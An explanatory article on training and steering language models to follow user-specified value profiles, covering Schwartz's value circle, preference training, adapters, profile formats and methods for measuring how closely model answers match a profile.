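# Training and Steering Language Models to Follow User-Specified Value Profiles

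## What a value profile is and what it means to steer a model by one

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice as well as facts, and the right advice often depends on what the person asking cares about. A value profile is a statement of which values a person or group puts first and how strongly, in numbers or in words. Steering a model by a value profile means making its answers express those priorities, by any technical method. Steerability is how closely the answers match the profile. A model's default values are the ones it expresses when nobody has specified any.

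Suppose a woman with a salaried job and ten months of savings asks a model whether she should resign and open a bicycle workshop. If her profile puts security first, a well-steered model would advise her to keep her job, run the workshop on Saturdays, and resign only once it has covered its own rent for six months. If her profile puts independence first, the model would advise her to resign now and use her savings to spend ten months working for herself. Both answers can acknowledge that the business may fail and that the job is dull, but the value her profile puts first decides the recommendation.

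Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, put a similar question to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Someone has won a six-month funded residency to document street vendors, with no boss and a free choice of cities, but also organizes medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and feeds a sister's newborn twins late in the evening. The model recommended staying home when the researchers supplied only the person's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. It recommended the residency when they instead supplied a value profile with achievement and self-direction near the top. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their aim, so it is little evidence of how often the method works.

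### Schwartz's values and the circle

Much of the research on steering takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people rank against one another. A value such as security can affect decisions about jobs, marriage and voting, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a particular object or action. This breadth appeals to people who build advice systems, because knowing that someone prioritizes security helps in advising them whether to resign, while knowing which brand of car they prefer does not. Researchers usually score each value relative to the person's own average, since someone who rates every value as very important reveals little about their priorities.

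Schwartz's original theory has ten values.

| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
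| Security | Safety and stability, one's own and society's | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values in the table form a circle in the order listed, with the last row next to the first. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge. Neighbours on the circle have similar motives, while values far apart tend to conflict because acting on one gets in the way of the other. For example, seeking personal success fits well with seeking authority but badly with dropping one's work to help a friend.

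The workshop question involves a conflict between self-direction and security, which sit on opposite sides of the circle. Universalism and power are also opposites. For example, a wholesaler who is the only buyer in a farming district might have to decide whether to use that position to force prices down. Doing so would serve power but conflict with universalism, which includes concern for fair treatment of everyone. Schwartz (2022) counts this conflict among those that people experience nearly everywhere. He adds that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. The woman with the bicycles could save cautiously at thirty and resign at forty, but a single piece of advice usually has to favour one value over the other.

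The circle can help predict the side effects of steering. If the theory is right, pushing an answer toward security should also pull it toward conformity and away from self-direction, even if no one asked for those changes. Schwartz reports support for the overall structure in samples from 67 nations, which is a lot for a psychological theory, but the details are less certain. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare the circle to the continuum of colours, where the borders between named values are partly a matter of convenience. They warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values drawn exactly opposite each other need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. In about half of the earlier samples that used one of the standard questionnaires, universalism and benevolence swapped places.

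The same researchers divided the values into nineteen narrower ones and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them students. Self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action. Universalism became concern for all people, care for nature, and tolerance. Power became dominance over people and control of resources, with the protection of one's public image ("face") as a separate value between power and security. Security became personal and societal, a distinction that is clearly useful. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that the researchers cite, people who valued societal security tended to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict views on the subject. A profile that lists only "security" therefore doesn't specify whether the user wants a steady income or a strict border policy.

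To see how often such conflicts come up in real chatbot use, Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran an automatic classifier over 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It found 92 requests for personal advice, and in 23 of them two central values came from different groups in Schwartz's scheme. That is a quarter of the advice requests, although 23 messages is a small number to base a percentage on. The count also leaves out conflicts that emerge only later in a conversation.

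### How a model gets its default values

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions paired with good answers and adjust the parameters to make those answers more probable.

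Then comes training on preferences, classically by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model to maximize

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. Without that penalty the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

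Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. Its inventors noticed that the best solution to the RLHF problem ties reward to probability: the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the question. When one compares two answers to the same question, that extra term cancels. So developers can train on the comparisons directly. Write r₊ for the ratio of new to old probability for the preferred answer, and r₋ for the same ratio for the rejected one. DPO minimizes

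−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In plain words, training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model began.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these stages sets a model's values. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of three to eight billion parameters and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. A stance on immigration is cruder than a Schwartz value, so the results apply to value profiles only by analogy. Most of the change in the models' stances happened during supervised fine-tuning, and it happened quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, the probability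 of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Each model had moved toward its data, since 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was assembled to teach values. The experiments leave out pretraining, where values may also enter.

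Preference training on two popular datasets changed the model's positions much less. The authors call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since PPO on one of the datasets still raised support on climate change by 0.20. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in tone and length and seldom in the position they take. To check this, they built 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. DPO on these pairs did move the model, strongly where it already leaned the right way and only partly where it leaned against. PPO still barely moved it, probably because of the distance penalty. Paired answers meant to train a value into a model must therefore disagree about that value.

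Standard preference training also pools everybody's comparisons. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) write in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the method fits the average preference and treats differences between people as noise, so the woman who wants security and the woman who wants independence both get the same defaults.

### Adapters and system messages

Retraining a whole model for each value would take a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less. Developers freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on, called an adapter, whose output the model adds to that of its own layers. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA might learn two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the full table. Poole and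 Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the nineteen values, using DPO on pairs in which one answer strongly expressed the value and the other did not. Developers can switch an adapter on for one user and off for the next.

Steering a model with a system message requires no training. The developer places this text before the conversation to tell the model how to behave throughout it, and the user normally never sees it. In their system message, Poole and Jahanbakhsh first instruct the model to give short, decisive advice and avoid psychological jargon. They then list up to two values that the user holds strongly and others that matter less to the user, and define each one.

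### Steerability with intensity

Saying that an answer "reflects" a value leaves out how much. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, give a definition that includes strength. Let x be the question, and let the profile be a list of pairs (aᵢ, λᵢ), where aᵢ is a value and λᵢ the strength the user wants for it. The model reads the question and the list and produces an answer y. Write I(y | x, aᵢ) for the measured strength of value aᵢ in that answer. The model is steerable if

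I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i.

Value intensity, the measured strength of a value in a text, runs from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports). Suppose the woman's profile sets security at +7 and self-direction at −2. An answer that tells her to keep her job but dwells on the joys of being her own boss might measure +7 on security and +4 on self-direction. It gives the advice she would expect but doesn't meet the definition, because its self-direction score is six points above the target.

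The definition is stricter than what most experiments test, including those by Kim and colleagues, but it doesn't specify how close a match must be. Kim and colleagues ask for only four levels, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", and mainly report the gain, which is the intensity of the steered answer minus that of the default answer. The gain doesn't measure how closely an answer matches the profile. A model whose default answers already score +7 on security matches our cautious user with no gain, and a model with a large gain can overshoot the target. Scores also can't be compared across values, because the researchers calibrate each scale separately. An answer that scores +5 on security may not be as emphatic as one that scores +5 on power.

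Sorensen and colleagues call the general ability steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization to a single user as a case of it. It differs from Overton pluralism, the aim of *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), in which one answer sets out all the reasonable views. The woman would get both the case for staying and the case for leaving. It also differs from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70 percent of a country would tell her to stay, the model would tell her to stay 70 percent of the time.

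### Where a profile can enter

The easiest way to steer a model by a value profile is to write the profile into the system message or next to the question, which leaves the model itself unchanged. This works even when a company sells access to a model but keeps its parameters private. Google does this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh could test only prompting on it.

Developers can also use profiles in the training data or the reward. For the training data, they write examples in which the good answer is the one that fits a stated profile, so that the model learns to follow profiles it has never seen. For the reward, they use a separate reward model for each objective and add up the scores, weighting each by how much that objective matters to the user.

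The remaining methods work inside the model. Developers can train a separate model or adapter for each value or objective and combine their parameters in proportions set by the profile. They can also leave the parameters alone and change the activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. To do this, they compare the activations on text that expresses a value with those on text that does not, extract a direction from the difference, and add it to the activations while the model is answering. Developers can combine any of these methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best-aligned system used LoRA adapters for the two values most relevant to the question and a system message naming those values.

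## Recording a person's values in a form a model can use

The form of a value profile limits what a model can learn from it. The table shows how five forms might describe the woman with the bicycle workshop, assuming she puts security first.

| Form | Her profile | What it takes to collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference weights | 0.7 security, 0.3 independence | A slider | Covers only the objectives on the list |
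| Questionnaire scores | Personal security +1.4, achievement +1.1, freedom of action −0.3, and sixteen more | 57 short questions | Describes her life in general, not this decision |
| Free text | "Wants a dependable income, will take risks once the rent is covered" | Her own writing, or a record of her past judgments | May give the wrong reason for her choices |
| Persona or demographic label | "Woman, 41, office worker" | Almost nothing | Swaps her values for those of a typical group member |
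| Learned numbers | 0.31, −1.07, and thirty more | A few survey answers from her and thousands from other people | She can't read or correct them |

Preference weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one. They suit a developer who already has a reward model for each objective and only needs to know how to combine the scores. They can't record that a user objects to something, since the lowest weight is zero. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the security scores run from 0 to 1 and the independence scores from 0 to 10, a weight of 0.3 on independence can outweigh 0.7 on security.

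### Scoring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their profiles from the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz designed to measure his nineteen values. Each of its 57 items describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the wording is indirect because people who have never thought about their values in the abstract can still recognize someone who resembles them. Nine in ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes.

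Each value has three items. Suppose the woman rates the three achievement items 5, 5 and 6. Her raw achievement score is their average, 5.3. The next step, called centering, subtracts her average rating across the whole questionnaire. If that average is 4.2, her centered score is

5.3 − 4.2 = +1.1

A man who also scores 5.3 on achievement but gives nearly everything a 5 or a 6, so that his average is 5.5, has a centered score of −0.2. A model that received only the raw scores would treat the two as equally ambitious, although achievement stands out among her values and is slightly below average among his. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centering for comparisons between people because attitudes and behaviour depend on how important opposing values are relative to each other. Centering also helps a model tell which values to play down. Poole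 and Jahanbakhsh identify the low-priority values in their prompts by their negative scores, which can't occur on the raw scale from 1 to 6.

Centering can discard useful information, though. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found in five samples that people's average ratings were almost identical to the largest component of variation in their answers, which accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variance. Centering removes nearly all of that component. Some of it is just a habit of choosing high ratings, but Borg and Bardi argue that some of it reflects how strongly values guide a person overall. Someone who averages 2.0 and scores 3.1 on achievement gets the same +1.1 as the woman, even though he has said that achievement describes him only a little. A developer who wants to know how strongly to steer should probably keep the average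 as well as the centered scores.

A negative score is also easy to misread. A centered score of −0.5 on tradition means that the woman cares about tradition less than she cares about most things, not that she opposes it. On the intensity scale Kim and colleagues use, a negative number does mean opposition. Schwartz's older questionnaire let people mark a value as "opposed to my values", but none of the 327 British psychology students in one of Borg and Bardi's samples did. Turning −0.5 into an instruction to reject tradition would therefore misdescribe most users.

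Small differences between scores are unreliable. With three items per value, changing one answer by one point moves the score by a third of a point, which is enough to reverse the order of two values with similar scores. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72 for the nineteen values, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly, and the least reliable value scores only 0.48. Shorter questionnaires save time but make this problem worse. The TIVI, the shorter of the two questionnaires in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, has one item for each of the ten original values, so a single careless answer determines the whole score for a value. None of Schwartz's questionnaires mentions a context. He accepts that people's priorities at work or at home can differ from their general ones, and the woman may well be cautious about money and adventurous about everything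 else.

### Group labels and group profiles

Most users will never fill in a questionnaire, but a company often already knows their age, sex and country. A developer can put those facts in the prompt and let the model infer the values it associates with such people. This produces a stereotype, which poorly describes anyone who differs from the rest of the group. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, demographic prompts matched users' values hardly any better than prompts with no personal information.

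Kim and colleagues tested whether models predict a group's survey answers better from a value profile than from the group's name. They built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5 percent of OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, they scored how strongly each answer supports a value and averaged those scores, weighted by the share of the group that chose each answer. If 60 percent chose an answer that scores +5 on security and 40 percent chose one that scores −2, the group gets 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. They also gave more weight to answers whose wording was closer in meaning to the value, averaged over all the questions, and put the result on a common scale. Three models then predicted each group's most common answer to the remaining questions.

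| Model | Accuracy with the group label only (%) | Accuracy with a value profile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8 | 59.1 |

The averages combine some very different results. Phi-4's accuracy on religious groups rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent, while its accuracy on regional groups fell from 60.3 to 57.2 percent. GLM-4 got worse on four of the eight kinds of group, including political party and ideology, where the label alone already gives a model a good deal of information about how people answer survey questions.

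The comparison also favours the profiles because, unlike the labels, they contain information from a sample of the group's own answers. Some of the gain may come from that extra evidence and have little to do with values. The task was also to predict the most common answer in a group, so even a perfect score would only show that the model had an accurate stereotype. It would still give the wrong answer for a Catholic who disagrees with most other Catholics.

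### Profiles in words

A system can instead describe an individual if it has a record of her past judgments. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) turned such records into short written profiles using two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a sample of one person's ratings, such as which chatbot replies she found toxic, and describes the values that would explain them. One profile included "High tolerance for offensive language". The decoder reads this profile and predicts how the same person rated other items. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the encoder without further training. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, as the decoder and tested it on people whose ratings were not used to train it.

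To find out how much the written profile preserves, they compared decoders that received different information about the rater. A decoder's loss is a measure of how improbable it thought the person's actual ratings were, so a lower loss means better predictions. The information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

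Suppose the decoder's loss is 1.00 with no information about a person, 0.90 with her original ratings and 0.92 with only her profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.08, so the profile keeps 80 percent of the information. In the experiments, Gemini's profiles kept more than 70 percent on each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments.

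That is good compression for a few lines of text, but the percentage is a share of what the decoder could learn from the ratings. Even the full ratings leave much of a person's behaviour unpredictable. The "raters" in the moral-judgment dataset are about 4,500 separate values, rights and duties, each treated as if it were a person, so the evidence about real people comes from the other three datasets.

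Demographic facts added little on most of the datasets. They beat the written profiles only on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts many answers. On the toxicity data, the researchers grouped people who shared a profile, and these groups were spread almost evenly across age, sex and the other demographic categories, so demographics would have missed what people disagreed about. Still, the decoder usually did best when it received both demographics and a profile, so demographics contain some information that the profiles don't.

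Sorensen and colleagues also checked that the decoder responded sensibly to the profiles. Asked whether refusing a vaccine is moral, it gave a 92 percent probability of "moral" under a profile that stressed individual liberty and a 94 percent probability of "immoral" under one that stressed the collective good. When Gemini was shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, which made the matching easier.

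The main danger is that different values can explain the same judgments. If the woman has always advised her friends to keep their jobs, she may value security, or she may be thinking of the children those friends support. The encoder may infer the wrong value, and the model's output will then be wrong when the two values support different choices. A written profile at least lets her see the mistake. The researchers suggest letting people edit an inferred profile or write their own, which would also let them decide what to reveal. Another way to protect privacy is to assign each user to one of a few shared profiles. With eight shared profiles, the decoder predicted toxicity ratings and political opinions about as well as with individual ones, but it did worse on hate speech.

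### Learned profiles

Verbal descriptions can also be vague about how strong a preference is. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B to suggest food for 23 simulated people. When the prompt described each person's true tastes in a sentence, such as "strongly loves bold heat and somewhat prefers plant-based dishes", the model did 4.4 points worse than the researchers' own system, which had to infer those tastes from the person's choices. When the prompt also gave the exact figures, such as +0.9 for spiciness and +0.4 for vegetarian food, the model did about as well as their system.

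Their system uses survey answers instead of a written description. The researchers trained it on the answers of 3,956 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on religion, politics, work and family. An encoder turns a person's answers into 32 numbers and estimates how uncertain each one is. The researchers train the encoder to produce the numbers that best predict the person's answers to other questions, without deciding in advance what each number stands for. A second small network, called a hypernetwork because its output changes how another network behaves, converts the 32 numbers into a steering vector, which the system adds to Llama's activations at the tenth layer. The vectors point in different directions for different users but all have the same length, so the overall strength of the push is the same for everyone.

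A steered model might predict people's answers better just because it sounds more like a typical survey respondent. To rule this out, the researchers also steered it with the average profile and with another person's profile. They ran the test on the World Values Survey, on PrimeX (a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and their beliefs about the world) and on 300 simulated diners. The last column shows the results of putting the person's own answers in the prompt instead.

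| Test | Own profile (%) | Average profile (%) | Someone else's profile (%) | Own answers in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| PrimeX | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Simulated diners | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 |

The person's own profile beat a stranger's by 2.3, 5.3 and 12.1 points, so the system picks up something about the individual. On PrimeX, though, more than half of the difference arises because a stranger's profile does worse than the average one, which the person's own profile beats by 2.4 points. The advantage over prompting is clear for the diners but too small to distinguish from chance on PrimeX.

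On the World Values Survey, the steered model did worse than a simple alternative. Only 27 percent of the answers differed from the most common answer to the question, so always guessing the most common one would have been right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for the steered model. Predicting answers directly from the profile's 32 numbers, without Llama, was right 78.9 percent of the time, so most of the information in the profile is lost when it is passed to the language model. All of these experiments used one fairly old model with eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of either a vector or a prompt.

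The system needs few answers. After each one, it picks the question whose answer is expected to help most in predicting the rest, and it stops when no remaining question is expected to help enough. On the World Values Survey, it asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions and achieved about 94 percent of the improvement it would have got from asking them all. A standard adaptive questionnaire achieved less than half of the full improvement. On PrimeX, the system asked about a quarter of the available questions and achieved 62.5 percent of the full improvement.

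Such a short interview makes consent harder to judge, because people may not realize how much they are revealing. The main direction in which VISTA's steering vectors vary runs from secular to religious and traditional views. It also correlated at 0.49 with how much British respondents valued loyalty, authority and purity on a separate moral questionnaire that was not given to the system. Poole and Jahanbakhsh hold that any value profile, whether it comes from a questionnaire or from someone's behaviour, requires informed consent that the user can withdraw. They also warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to persuade them, so a profile collected to help the woman decide about her workshop could help a lender sell her a loan for it. They see no technical way to separate the two uses and suggest telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values.

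## Measuring whether a model follows a value profile

A developer who tries a steering method before choosing a test can nearly always find a test that the method passes. Suppose a model already tends to tell people to keep their jobs. If the developer tests it only on users who put security first, even a method that does nothing will seem to work. It is safer to choose the questions, target profiles, scorer and baseline before any steering starts.

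Test questions have to bring values into conflict, or the same answer will fit different profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 such questions, each involving two values from different groups in Schwartz's scheme, with a defensible case on both sides. Kim and colleagues instead took 100 prompts from each of five existing collections, including OpinionQA and two sets of moral scenarios. Questions written for the test guarantee a conflict, but they are tidier than what people type into a chatbot.

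The target profiles should include unusual ones. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that tests built from chat logs mostly contain common requests. For example, people often ask a chatbot to make a text longer and more formal, but seldom shorter and more formal. Few people prize both security and novelty, and a good average score can hide a model's failure to serve those who do. To cover such people, Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 of their 959 survey respondents, eight for each of the nineteen values, whose profiles differed as much as possible.

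The obvious baseline is the model's default answer, which usually fits some users by luck. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, the default answers had a correlation of 0.131 with the users' profiles, although the model had no information about the users. The baseline also determines how much room there is to improve. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, steered models toward both poles of a trait, asked them yes-or-no questions about it, and measured how far a prompt moved the model toward a pole as a share of the distance between the poles. A model that already gives security-minded replies 90 percent of the time can move only 0.1 further in that direction but 0.9 in the other, so a test should always include both directions.

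### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

To measure steering, Chang and colleagues place each text in a space that has one axis for each attribute, such as reading difficulty or formality, with every axis scaled from 0 to 1. The source text, the user's target, and the model's output are each points in this space. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the output to the target.

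Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. The source is at (0.2, 0.4), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The target is (0.6, 0.4), and the model's output lands at (0.5, 0.7). It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is

√(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316

That number doesn't tell the developer what went wrong, so Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change:

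0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The model delivered three quarters of what the user asked for. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the change the model actually made. The text moved by 0.3 on each axis, a total distance of 0.424, so orthogonality is

0.3 / 0.424 = 0.71

Orthogonality therefore measures side effects, on a scale from 0, when all the movement was along the line of the request, to 1, when none of it was. In the example, the text moved at 45 degrees to the direction the user wanted.

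The test used 2,048 rewriting goals, 32 for each of 64 source texts drawn from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses. Each goal changed three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length). Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked the level of every attribute at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved the text in a direction about 46 degrees away from the requested one. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount (median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version) but hardly better at leaving the other attributes alone. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

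When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read without mentioning formality, the text also became more formal. This side effect matches a common association, since difficult texts are often formal. The model did worse on requests that went against the association. Its median error was 0.535 when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when it moved them in the same direction.

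Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave more detailed instructions but no warning to leave everything else alone. Orthogonality, however, stayed high under every prompt tested. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the smallest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, the 8B model reached an error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did. Each doubling of N cut the error by at most 0.031, so the method takes a lot of compute.

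Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. They used an easier test with only two axes, difficulty and formality, and requested one change at a time. The table gives averages over 1,024 goals.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
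| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the error by more than half, almost entirely by bringing the amount of change closer to the request. Side effects did not improve. The untrained model's orthogonality is low partly because it copied the source text in 13 percent of cases. Copying causes no side effects, but its miscalibration is exactly 1 because none of the requested change happens. Measuring only side effects can therefore be misleading. The model trained only to avoid them, shown in the last row, has the best orthogonality in the table but follows requests worse than a model that returns every text unchanged.

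These attributes are surface features of a text that fixed formulas can compute from word counts, sentence lengths and parts of speech. Chang and colleagues chose them so that any error would come from the model and not the scorer. The same geometry applies to values if the model's default answer replaces the source text. If the first axis in the example is security and the second is conformity, the woman with the bicycle workshop asks for more cautious advice, and the model gives her most of the caution she wanted along with a lecture on what her family will think.

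The scores are harder to interpret for values, though. No formula computes how much security an answer expresses, so a scorer's mistake can look like a side effect. Distances also make sense only if a step of 0.1 means about the same on every axis. Chang and colleagues assume that the model can reach the target, but Schwartz's theory predicts that security and conformity tend to rise together, so some of the movement this scheme counts as error may be normal for security-minded advice. Before attributing this movement to a fault in the model, a developer could check how far the two values move together in advice that people write.

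### Scoring the strength of a value by ranking

Researchers usually score a value by asking an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, for a numerical rating. Kim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, with several models giving ratings from −10 to +10. They compared the ratings with scores they derived from rankings, in which a model only has to put texts in order.

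| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree on whether a text supports or opposes the value | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change in score when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |

Models that disagree about whether a text deserves a 4 or an 8 can still agree that it is more supportive than another text, and ranking makes use of this agreement. A disagreement rate of 29 percent still seems high, but the average gap is under three points on a twenty-point scale, so most of the disputed texts probably have scores near zero.

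To turn rankings into scores, Kim and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, a standard formula for the probability of a ranking. Each text i has a hidden strength θᵢ. The probability that a text comes first is its share of the total:

e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂ + … + e^θₖ)

The formula then removes that text and applies the same rule to the remaining ones to fill second place, and so on down the ranking. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of the whole ranking. For three texts with strengths 2, 1 and 0, the order from strongest to weakest has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the reverse order has a probability of 0.02. The researchers work backwards, collecting many rankings and finding the strengths that make those rankings most probable.

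They first did this for the whole collection, mostly by comparing texts in pairs, which gave them a library of reference texts with known strengths. To score a new answer, they draw five reference texts, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly supportive, and ask a judge to rank all six. They repeat this three times with new draws. The strengths of the reference texts stay fixed, so they only have to estimate the answer's strength. If the judge keeps placing the woman's advice just below a text at +8 and just above one at +3, its score for security will fall between the two.

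Twenty-five people checked the results. The library's scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people compared two texts, they agreed with the library's order 85.3 percent of the time.

Every value needs its own three rankings, so scoring one answer on ten values takes thirty calls to the judge. The scores are also coarse, because they rest on only five reference texts across a twenty-point scale. Half a point on a single answer means very little, although averages over 500 prompts are steadier. Kim and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B as the judge because its rankings were the least biased, but it was also one of the ten models they tested, and it came out among the most steerable. They report no sign of favouritism, but a judge from outside the test would have removed the doubt.

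### Comparing an answer with a whole profile

A score for each value still leaves the question of how well the answer as a whole fits the person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use two main measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the values in the profile with their order in the answer. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n values and no ties, it equals

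1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares amounts. The developer turns both sets of scores into shares that sum to one, P for the profile and Q for the answer, and averages them to get M. The divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the values. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

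The two measures can rank the same answers differently. Suppose the woman values security far more than anything else, and achievement slightly more than benevolence.

| | Security | Achievement | Benevolence | Rank correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her profile | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | | |
| Answer A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.042 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

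Answer A ranks the three values in the right order but weights them almost equally, so she would probably find it indecisive. Answer B gives security its full weight but swaps two values she barely distinguishes. A scores better on rank correlation and B on divergence. B is surely the better answer for this user, since small differences in questionnaire scores are unreliable. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report both measures, along with how often the profile's top one, two or three values are among the top values in the answer.

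Rank correlation has a further weakness when most scores are tied. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people who rate a text on nineteen values and each see only a faint trace of one. If they pick different values, they agree on seventeen of the nineteen, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any value, they agree completely and the correlation is undefined. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid most of this problem by scoring only the values relevant to the question. But the classifier that identifies the relevant values also selects which values to steer toward. If it misses a value that matters to the user, the system won't express that value and the test won't detect the omission.

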